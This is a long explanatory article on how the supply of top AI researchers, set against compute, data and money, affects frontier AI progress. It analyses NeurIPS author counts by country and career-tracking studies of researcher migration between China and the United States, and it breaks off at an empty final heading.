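# The supply of top AI researchers and its effect on frontier AI progress

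## What frontier AI progress depends on

The supply of top AI researchers means the number of people who can advance the most capable AI systems, where they come from and where they work. Governments and companies compete for these people with visas, grants and very high pay because they believe that researchers decide who leads in AI. Economists and forecasters disagree about how true this is, because researchers also need chips, data and money, and all of these have grown together. Any estimate of what researchers contribute has to start with what goes into an AI model.

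A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without that feature improved by about 6 points a year.

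### Compute, data and money

Companies train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until its output fits the training material and scores well on set tasks. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, or *compute*. Companies use *training compute* for the final run, which produces the model they release, and *experimental compute* to test ideas beforehand. They also use compute to run finished models, for customers and increasingly for their own research.

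Most of the research budget goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the research spending that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public with the estimated cost of the final runs of their released models. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for trials at various scales, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. These figures are rough. Excluding one family of video models, for example, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

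Compute for final training runs and compute for experiments can move in opposite directions, so looking only at the final run can give a misleading picture of how much compute a lab uses. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

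Training data consists of text, code and images, and increasingly of exercises that people or other models write for the purpose. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress the field credits to better algorithms comes from better data. As a sign of the effort involved, Millidge points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that prepare training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as Millidge could tell, from the big AI labs.

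The inputs to frontier AI progress, including compute and researchers, all cost money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model.

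### What researchers do in a frontier lab

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether the idea deserves any compute. The researcher then writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, and builds a test that can detect a difference between them. If the new mix scores higher, the researcher still has to check that the gain doesn't come from a bug and that it is likely to hold in a model a thousand times larger. The change goes into the main training run only after those checks, and it has to work there alongside dozens of others.

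OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own research, describes the work in much the same way and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, gives a finer breakdown. It lists more than sixty tasks in a frontier lab under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Some resemble plant maintenance, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble or keeping a large cluster of chips working. Others depend almost entirely on judgement, such as deciding whether a training recipe that worked in a small trial is worth scaling up.

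*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Elsewhere, a government may make some of these choices. *Central priorities* are goals or methods that a government or a company's leadership picks for many researchers. Whether they speed up or slow down progress is a separate question.

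The jobs call for different abilities. *Engineering skill* is the ability to make very large systems work. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* is for someone to make sure that frontier models train reliably, efficiently and at scale. *Theoretical expertise* is an understanding, usually mathematical, of why learning methods work. It lets a researcher predict which changes will help, or how a model will behave at an untried size. One practical tool of this kind is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its compute and data. Researchers fit it to cheap small runs and use it to plan an expensive large one. People in the field also speak of *research taste*, which the forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes as the ability to spot promising directions and good sense about the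 scope and order of projects.

In practice, one person often has considerable skill in both research and engineering, and Anthropic gives its researchers and engineers the same job title. But the distinction affects whom outsiders can count. Many studies define a top researcher as anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Papers are a fair measure of theory and new ideas but a poor measure of engineering, so these studies may miss someone who has spent three years keeping training runs working at a company that publishes little.

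### How the inputs combine

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers call growth in this efficiency *algorithmic progress*, though better data also contributes to it.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how efficiency and compute work together. A lab trains a model with 1 unit of compute. A year later it has 4 units, and its researchers have meanwhile found improvements that make each unit do the work of 3. The new model comes out as good as one that the old methods would have needed 12 units to produce:

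4 (training compute) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 12 (effective compute)

With the chips alone the lab would have reached 4, and with the improvements alone 3.

Money contributed to the efficiency factor of 3 as well as the factor of 4, so the two numbers don't separate the effect of money from that of talent. The researchers found their improvements by running experiments, which used chips, and some of the gain may have come from data the lab bought. Nobody knows the size of the efficiency factor precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

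Simple multiplication also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally, but some of the most important improvements do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from those years from a model one at a time and measured the loss. At small scale, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature explained less than another tenfold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. They found much of the rest when they varied the scale. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the design it replaced in a small run and a 26-fold advantage in a run with thirty times the compute.

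When the results are extrapolated to frontier scale, most of the measured gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so the extrapolation is a long one. If it holds, a few people with the right idea mattered enormously, but their idea produced large gains only because investment in chips continued. Counting the able researchers working in a given year would reveal very little about either factor.

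### Telling cause from effect

Good researchers may put a lab or a country in the lead, but a lead also attracts good researchers, who want to work where the strongest models are. It also attracts investors, whose money pays for chips and more researchers. Observing at one point in time that the leading lab has the best staff therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

The effects of talent and compute are hard to separate. Scaling laws, reasoning models and language models built on the Transformer all came out of OpenAI and Google, which have abundant compute, pay extremely well and probably employ the best people. *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats this as evidence that compute helps labs innovate, but the same examples could support the view that talent matters more.

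Tracking labs over time is of limited help in separating the effects of staff and compute on progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew roughly threefold a year. When two inputs grow at nearly the same pace, no statistical method can confidently separate their effects. The same problem arises within a single company. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers took up coding agents, but the compute available to them had also grown a great deal, as the company points out.

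Ideas also spread between research groups. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A lab's models therefore depend partly on researchers it never hired, which makes its results harder to attribute to its own staff.

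A randomised trial would resolve most of the uncertainty about how much progress depends on researchers and how much on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could give its teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and see which teams make more progress, though they concede that this would be expensive. Their cheapest substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would be useful, but they would be informed opinions rather than measurements. The existing attempt to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers uses company data, and they call it inconclusive.

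### Why forecasters care

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back everything else. If researchers are the bottleneck, visa rules and doctoral programmes set the pace of AI progress, and forecasters should watch enrolments and migration. If compute is the bottleneck, they should watch chip factories, power stations and capital markets. In that case, a thousand researchers moving from one country to another may change who makes the next advance but have little effect on when it happens.

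*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the essay argues that ingenuity and copying probably can't make up for a gap that wide. However, the labs it compares all have able researchers already, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a rich lab that lost its own.

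Speeding up one part of AI development may do little to speed up the whole. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineers at a lab about 1.6 times as fast, but speed up AI progress overall by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithmic progress is one part of the total. These figures are one observer's guess. Hiring more engineers would also speed up overall progress by less than it speeds up engineering, for the same reason.

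### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have no randomised trial to rely on, so they have studied the question in several other ways. The closest to a trial is a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a mass dismissal of scientists, that changes the supply of people for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
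|---|---|---|
| Head counts of authors at leading conferences | Where top researchers studied and where they work | Misses people who do not publish; says nothing about cause |
| Career tracking | Who moves, who stays and who returns | People who move differ from people who stay |
| Descriptions of institutions | Who pays for research and who chooses its goals | Cannot say which arrangement works better |
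| Case studies of labs | How a particular team reached a result | Writers tend to pick labs that succeeded |
| Natural experiments in history | What a sudden gain or loss of scientists did to output | Older sciences needed far less equipment |
| Economic models | How far compute could stand in for people, under stated assumptions | Results shift with the assumptions, and data is thin |
| Tests of AI systems on research tasks | Which parts of the work depend less on scarce people | Test tasks are tidier than work in a lab |
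| Studies of state programmes | Whether public money and centrally chosen goals raised output | Governments often back fields that were already promising |

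## Head counts of top AI researchers by country

The most direct way to compare countries is to take the author list of a leading conference and find out where each author studied and now works. Analysts have done this for the NeurIPS conferences of 2019, 2022 and 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, China went from employing about a tenth of the authors to employing more of them than the United States.

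### The 2025 count

In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the latest and largest count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40% of these authors. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS takes submissions. Researchers enter their own histories there (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang used AI tools to process the entries and had people check the results.

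Each author was assigned an origin, meaning the country of their undergraduate degree, and a workplace. The retention rate is the share of researchers from a given country of origin who work there. The Korean newspaper Herald Business (헤럴드경제) printed many of the underlying numbers in *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), and they add up to a sample of 10,280 people.

| Place | Authors working there | Share of all workplaces | Share of all origins | Retention rate |
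|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,174 | 40.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| United States | 3,514 | 34.2% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| Europe without the UK | 706 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 60.1% |
| South Korea | 487 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 77.2% |
| United Kingdom | 312 | 3.0% | – | – |
| Singapore | 271 | 2.6% | – | – |
| India | – | – | 4.0% | – |

Europe employs 706 of these researchers and trained about 660. It keeps the smallest share of its graduates among the four places with a published rate, but it attracts enough people from elsewhere to make up for those who leave. ETH Zurich and Oxford both fell out of the ranking of top institutions. South Korea employs 487 and trained about 590. KAIST, its leading technical university, rose from fifteenth to third in the ranking, behind Peking University and Tsinghua University.

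India's share of researchers by country of origin fell from 6.2% in 2022 to 4%, and no Indian institution appears among the top 30 in either year. Singapore is the smallest of these places but has the most authors per resident. It has 271, or about 45 per million residents, compared with about 10 per million in the United States, and two of its universities now rank in the top 20.

### Home-grown and imported researchers

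Multiplying a country's share of origins by its retention rate gives the share of all top researchers who took their first degree there and also work there:

China: 0.57 × 0.69 ≈ 0.39

United States: 0.13 × 0.89 ≈ 0.12

China employs 41% of the total, and only 118 of the 4,174 authors working there took their first degree elsewhere. The United States employs 34%, or 3,514 people. About two thirds of them (2,300) came from abroad, a little over half of those from China. *Voices of Innovation*, an earlier study of leading researchers in the United States by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar share, with 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated.

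China and the United States produce top researchers at about the same rate per head. The sample contains about 4.3 times as many authors of Chinese origin as of American origin (57% against 13%), but China also has a little over four times as many people. South Korea produces nearly three times as many top researchers per head as either country.

China's rise since 2022 comes about equally from producing a larger share of the world's top AI researchers and from retaining a larger share of those it produces. Carnegie puts the Chinese-origin share in 2022 at 46% and the retention rate at 57%, so home-grown researchers working in China made up about 26% of the world total. If retention had stayed at 57%, the larger Chinese-origin share in 2025 would have raised that to about 32%. The rise in retention to 69% brought it to 39%. Ma and Yang suggest that more graduates stay because China's AI industry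 has more jobs and because American visa rules have become tighter, especially for graduate students in science. Both explanations are plausible, but a head count can't show how much each contributed.

The United States has become more dependent on Chinese researchers during the same period, even though the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who work there fell from 32% to 21%. The total number of Chinese-origin researchers grew so quickly that they now make up about 36% of researchers in the United States, up from about 32%.

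### What "net gain" and "30 to 1" mean

Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. A reader could easily take these for the year's arrivals and departures. They are the number of sampled authors who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there:

United States: 3,514 − 1,369 = +2,145

China: 4,174 − 5,903 = −1,729

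Someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 1998 adds as much to the American figure as someone who arrived last year, so the United States could show a large net gain in a year when nobody moved there. The figures also cover only the 10,280 people in the sample.

Carnegie found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. Journalists have misread this ratio too. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (IANS, 2026) described it as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) included a summary that referred to the "opposite journey", which invites the same mistake. The ratio doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return, because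 someone who studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in California and now works in Shanghai isn't counted on either side.

The ratio is also based on very few Americans in China. About 1,250 authors of Chinese origin work in the United States, so a ratio of 30 to 1 implies roughly 42 Americans in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives about ten. Two more Americans in the 2022 sample would have lowered that year's ratio from 46 to 39, and two fewer would have raised it to 58, so the apparent fall from 46 to 30 deserves little weight.

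### The 2019 and 2022 editions

The series began at MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. The first edition, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), used a random sample of 175 papers by 675 authors from the 2019 conference. American institutions employed nearly 60% of the authors, compared with 10.6% for Chinese institutions and 10.2% for European ones. China was already the largest country of origin, but only 34% of its researchers worked in China, while 56% were in the United States. Of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate studies in the United States, 88% had stayed.

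MacroPolo also calculated that the United States would have lost 29% of its top researchers if every researcher of Chinese origin had been forced to leave. On Carnegie's 2025 figures, the loss would be about 36%.

By the second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of researchers of Chinese origin had risen from 29% to 47%. MacroPolo placed 42% of the 2022 authors in the United States and, according to MIT Technology Review (2024), 28% in China. Carnegie now gives different figures for the same conference, which The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports as 46.4% for the United States and 27.1% for China.

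| Conference and source | Authors in sample | Work in US | Work in China | Chinese origin | Chinese retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | nearly 60% | 10.6% | 29% | 34% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 42% | 28% | 47% | – |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | about 3,150 (implied) | 46.4% | 27.1% | 46.3% | 56.6% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% |

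The most likely reason for the difference is that Ma and Yang recounted 2022 with a larger sample. 헤럴드경제 gives 1,460 researchers of Chinese origin for that year, and if they made up 46.3% of the sample, it contained about 3,150 people. MacroPolo's sample had 867 people, from 186 papers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* states a margin of error of 7 points, the margin expected for 186 independent observations. It is right to base the margin on papers rather than people because co-authors often work in the same place, so they aren't independent. The gap between 42% and 46% is well within that margin.

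MacroPolo and Carnegie give different figures for 2022, and mixing them can produce changes that never happened. MacroPolo put South Korea's share of top researchers by country of origin at 2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, while Carnegie put it at 4.8%. South Korea's 2025 share of 5.7% is almost triple MacroPolo's figure but only 0.9 points above Carnegie's. China overtakes the United States with either baseline, but the American decline since 2022 is 8 points with one and 12 with the other.

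That decline is also in share, not in numbers. NeurIPS accepted about 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by around 60%, while the number working in China more than tripled.

### The wider count in Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), seems to contradict Carnegie. It counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. Stanford HAI's accompanying summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), concludes that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far".

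The data can't support that conclusion because it excludes China. It comes from Zeki, a company that identifies people from their papers, data sets and models. The ranking is useful for the countries it includes, particularly when adjusted for population. Switzerland leads with 110.5 people per 100,000 inhabitants, just ahead of Singapore with 109.5. The Netherlands and Finland have 77.6 each, and the United States has 64.8.

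Zeki also sets a far lower bar than NeurIPS does. Its American total is almost sixteen times that of another company, Digital Science, which counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States and 51,000 in China. Digital Science's figures also appear in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese news site Phoenix's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. The counts for China agree more closely. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, reports a separate count of 52,000 researchers in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015.

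The size of China's lead depends on the definition as well. China has about 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States by Carnegie's count, and 3.6 times as many active researchers by Digital Science's. Similarly, MacroPolo noted that China's share of world research in citation-based studies tends to be larger when the threshold for inclusion is lower.

The AI Index also reports that the net flow of talent into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The chart labels the unit only as a "12-month rolling avg.", which probably means people per month, averaged over a year. The published values fit that reading, since multiplying each by twelve gives a whole number, within rounding (312 for the United States, −85 for Canada and −203 for India). If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. The 2025 gain is one person for every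 700 already there.

Carnegie reports a large American gain, while Stanford reports that the inflow has nearly stopped. Both can be right, because Carnegie counts the stock of researchers built up over whole careers and Stanford measures the flow over twelve months. If the flow stays close to zero, the stock will eventually shrink as people retire or leave, but that could take many years to show among conference authors.

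The Stanford figure also has limitations. Zeki doesn't track talent in China, so it may miss many moves between China and the United States, the most important route in Carnegie's data. People can also be slow to update their public profiles after a move, which would make the count for the latest year too low.

### How well a conference paper identifies top researchers

The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS roughly quadrupled, from 1,428 in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025. The acceptance rate hardly changed, at about 22% in 2019 and 26% in 2022. For 2025, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances, or about 25%. (Carnegie's total of 5,823 probably includes the conference's smaller tracks.) A steady acceptance rate doesn't mean that the accepted researchers remained equally exceptional. Because NeurIPS now accepts four times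 as many papers, many people in the 2025 count might not have got into the 2019 one, and a country whose AI research is expanding quickly will supply a large share of the newcomers.

Carnegie's sample may also be biased. MacroPolo drew papers at random and looked up every author, while Ma and Yang used only the authors whose full histories they could trace, who may differ from the other 60%. If researchers trained in China fill in their OpenReview profiles more completely than others do, the count overstates their share. A separate analysis by The Economist provides a partial check. According to 凤凰网, it found that 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* rounds the 2025 figure to half. The Economist's figure is 6 points below Carnegie's 57%, but the trend is the same.

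A third approach counts only first authors, who in this field have usually done most of the work on a paper. A chart of first authors' employers that spread on Chinese social media in mid-2026 also showed China in first place by 2025. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) commented on the chart in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI really overtaken America's?", 2026), which accepts the trend but objects to treating first authors at one conference as a measure of a country's whole strength in AI.

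Classifying people by the country of their first degree can be misleading in individual cases. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known researchers in computer vision, grew up in Sichuan but took a first degree at Princeton, so by this definition Li's origin is the United States. MacroPolo's definition of China includes Hong Kong. A workplace in China may also belong to an American company. Kaiming He was at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing when he and colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, a way to train much deeper models. According to Nature, that paper is the most cited research paper of this century. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

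The most serious weakness of conference counts is still that they miss people who don't publish, many of them at the companies that build frontier models. The AI Index notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the training code or parameter counts of their largest models. In Carnegie's ranking of institutions, Google fell from first in 2022 to seventh in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta dropped out of the top ten, which left Google as the only company there. Some of this change must come from the growth of Chinese universities, but some probably comes from companies publishing less. The AI Index attributes 87 of 2025's 95 notable models to industry alone and one to academia, so the institutions at the top of the talent ranking are mostly not the ones that build the models.

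The limited data on staff at these companies don't all match the conference figures. The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while about 36% of NeurIPS authors in the United States took their first degree in China. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. One model's credits and one leaked list are weak evidence, and the GPT-5 credits may include people who do no research. Still, a range from 15% to 50% suggests that the national average is a poor guide to any particular lab.

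A head count also gives equal weight to routine papers and papers that change the field. MacroPolo tried to correct for this in 2022 by separately examining the 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2%. The United States was "far and away" the leading workplace for that group. China has since taken the lead among all authors, but it may not lead among this top group.

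China does well on citations, another measure of impact. According to Stanford HAI, it accounted for 33 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, the latter close to its share of NeurIPS authors. The United States produced more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, although these also depend on chips and money. MacroPolo distrusts citation counts, partly because survey papers collect citations easily and groups of researchers sometimes agree to cite one another. CSET found that the most cited researchers were more likely to work in companies than the most published ones, so counting papers probably undervalues companies.

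### Theoretical expertise

A country's share of NeurIPS authors is a weak proxy for its share of theorists, because neither Carnegie nor MacroPolo counts theorists separately. Somebody who proves how much data a learning method needs and somebody who makes an image generator run faster each count as one author. MacroPolo wrote that NeurIPS focuses on theoretical advances in neural networks and deep learning, but Ma and Yang, writing for Carnegie, describe a broad range of technical work, including efficiency, scaling and model compression, much of which is closer to engineering.

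Degree counts are even less direct indicators. In 2020, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering and the United States about 500,000. The United States awarded slightly more per person, but very few of these graduates in either country will work on the theory of learning. Doctorates in mathematics are closer to the relevant skill, but American universities award many of theirs to foreign students, so, as with the conference counts, it is easy to confuse where researchers come from with where they work.

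The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, has the advantage of giving everyone the same problems. China and the United States took the top two places in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But each country sends only six students, and selection and training differ widely between countries. A strong team is evidence that a country can find and prepare a few gifted teenagers, but it doesn't show how many adults do theoretical research there or where the six will eventually work. Kaiming He, for example, earned a place at Tsinghua by winning a first prize in China's national physics olympiad, and is now a professor in Massachusetts.

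More direct evidence would come from applying Carnegie's method to the Conference on Learning Theory, or to STOC and FOCS, the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Each accepts at most a few hundred papers a year, so the samples would be small and one strong department could noticeably shift a country's share.

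## Studies that follow researchers' careers

Two head counts taken at different times cover different groups of people, so a change in a country's share doesn't show that anyone moved. For example, if 100 top researchers work in the United States and 50 in China, and another 100 people in China start publishing at the leading conference, the American share falls from 67% to 40% even though nobody has moved. To find out whether people are moving, an analyst has to pick named individuals and look up where they are some years later. The results of this career tracking apply only to the kind of people picked.

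### The 100 researchers of 2019

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. On average, a little over 2% of the group left the United States each year.

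Many of the 87 moved from universities into business during those six years. Forty-one now work for American companies, more than half of them at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Another 40 are professors, and 6 are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Three of the 87 founded companies in the United States.

Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded companies. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Losing ten researchers in a hundred can therefore matter a great deal, depending on which ten leave.

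The sample is only 100 researchers, so sampling error alone could put the true share who stayed anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers already working in America are leaving en masse.

The result is much weaker evidence about new arrivals. Everyone in the group had already got a visa, moved to America and published at a top conference by 2019. By now many of them will have permanent residence, a mortgage and children at school. A 22-year-old in Beijing who is choosing a doctoral programme has none of these ties, and has good options at home that barely existed ten years ago. If every such student stayed in China from now on, the figure of 87 would not change. Sheehan and Zhuang make the same point. They see signs that more of China's talented researchers never come to America, though they describe their data on this as limited.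 The rise in China's retention rate in the later Carnegie count supports them.

Timing also limits the study. It ends in late 2025, less than a year into President Trump's second term, and people with jobs and families can take years to act on a decision to leave.

### How returns can rise while few people leave

The Economist found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. It used a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and followed MacroPolo's method so that it could compare the two years.

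These are two snapshots, and many of the people in the 2025 one were still students in 2019 or had not yet left China. A small example with made-up numbers shows how returns can more than double while settled researchers mostly stay put. Start with 100 authors in 2019, of whom 12 are back in China and 88 are abroad. Over the next six years about a tenth of the 88 return, or 9 people, in line with what Sheehan and Zhuang found. Meanwhile 100 new authors finish degrees abroad, and 35 of them go home:

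(12 + 9 + 35) ÷ 200 = 28%

The two findings are consistent if roughly a third of recent graduates return. NeurIPS has grown so fast that newcomers probably outnumber the earlier group, and with 300 newcomers instead of 100, about 30% of them would have to return. That share matches the impression of one doctoral student at the University of Texas, who said in a Nikkei report republished by KrASIA that 70% of the AI researchers around them stay and 30% go back.

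The rise to 28% may be overstated. The 2025 sample misses graduates who joined secretive American labs and stopped publishing. It is more likely to include graduates who became professors in China, because they often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. The Economist raises both possibilities about its data. Sheehan and Zhuang avoid the problem because they looked up their 100 people whether or not those people still published.

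Research on other sciences shows a similar change. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that more than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. The brief summarises a working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who followed authors in very selective journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They defined returnees as authors with Chinese names whose affiliations moved from abroad to China. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half came from the United States.

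Ru and colleagues also used citations to test whether the best scientists were leaving. Between 2003 and 2022, the more cited half of Chinese scientists in America became about 3 percentage points more likely to return to China, relative to the less cited half. Almost all of that change came from chemistry. Chemists who returned later did better than similar colleagues who stayed, while life scientists who returned did worse. Because the results differ so much between neighbouring sciences, they are a poor guide to AI.

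By contrast, official Chinese statistics cited in Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* show the return rate for all Chinese students abroad rising from 14.6% in 2001 to 82.5% in 2019. This rate divides the number of students who came home in a year by the number who left that year, so it doesn't track individual students. When departures are growing quickly, it understates how many eventually return. It also covers every kind of student, including the many who go abroad for a degree and never plan to stay. Nearly all Chinese students could therefore return home even if most of those who earn science doctorates in America stay there.

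### US-trained scientists since 1980

In the largest tracking study, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with about 800,000 people of all nationalities who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019. They matched these graduates to their later publications with a machine-learning model they had trained on career histories that researchers post in a public register. Papers list where their authors work, so a series of papers from Seoul or Munich shows that a graduate has left the United States.

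About 10% of the graduates had left the United States after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after fifteen. These rates have been broadly stable for decades. Foreign nationals have made up more than 40% of graduates since the early 1990s, so the number who leave within fifteen years is only about half the number who came from abroad. Among recent graduates who left, about half went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East and South Asia went to China. So only about 2% of recent doctoral graduates had moved to China within five years.

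Between 20% and 30% of graduates with AI-related dissertations left within fifteen years, compared with almost a third in quantum science and less than a fifth in biotechnology. The AI figure covers only people who graduated by 2009, before the current methods took over the field, because later graduates did not yet have a fifteen-year record by 2024. AI dissertations became much more common only around 2017, so most AI graduates have had little time to leave.

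The study also leaves out people who stop publishing, including many at frontier labs, because its emigration rates cover only graduates with at least five papers.

Shvadron and colleagues then asked who uses the work of the scientists who leave. Patents cite the research they build on, so the patent owners' countries give a rough idea of where companies use that research.

| Share of worldwide patent citations | Papers written before leaving the US | Papers written after leaving |
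|---|---|---|
| From American patent owners | about 70% | about 50% |
| From owners in the new country | about 2% | about 10% |

When a researcher emigrates, the American share of citations to their work falls from 70% to 50%, though American owners remain the largest users of it. The American share of citations to foreign science in general is also 50%, so American companies draw on a former Stanford student in Beijing about as much as on any other scientist abroad. Simon (2026), in a policy brief, makes a related case that the United States has gained a great deal by training Chinese researchers and keeping many of them through their most productive years.

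It is doubtful how far this holds for frontier AI. AI labs keep many of their methods secret, and an employee who moves carries knowledge that no patent cites, so the new country could gain much more than 10% suggests. But Chinese labs publish many of their models and methods openly, so American companies can use work by researchers who returned. Patent data don't capture either of these channels well.

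The scientists who stay are somewhat more successful on average. Among those with any citations, stayers had about 4% more scientific citations and 10% more patent citations per paper in their first five years. Either the United States keeps the better scientists or working there makes them better, and the study can't fully separate the two.

### Rules on entry and exit in late 2026

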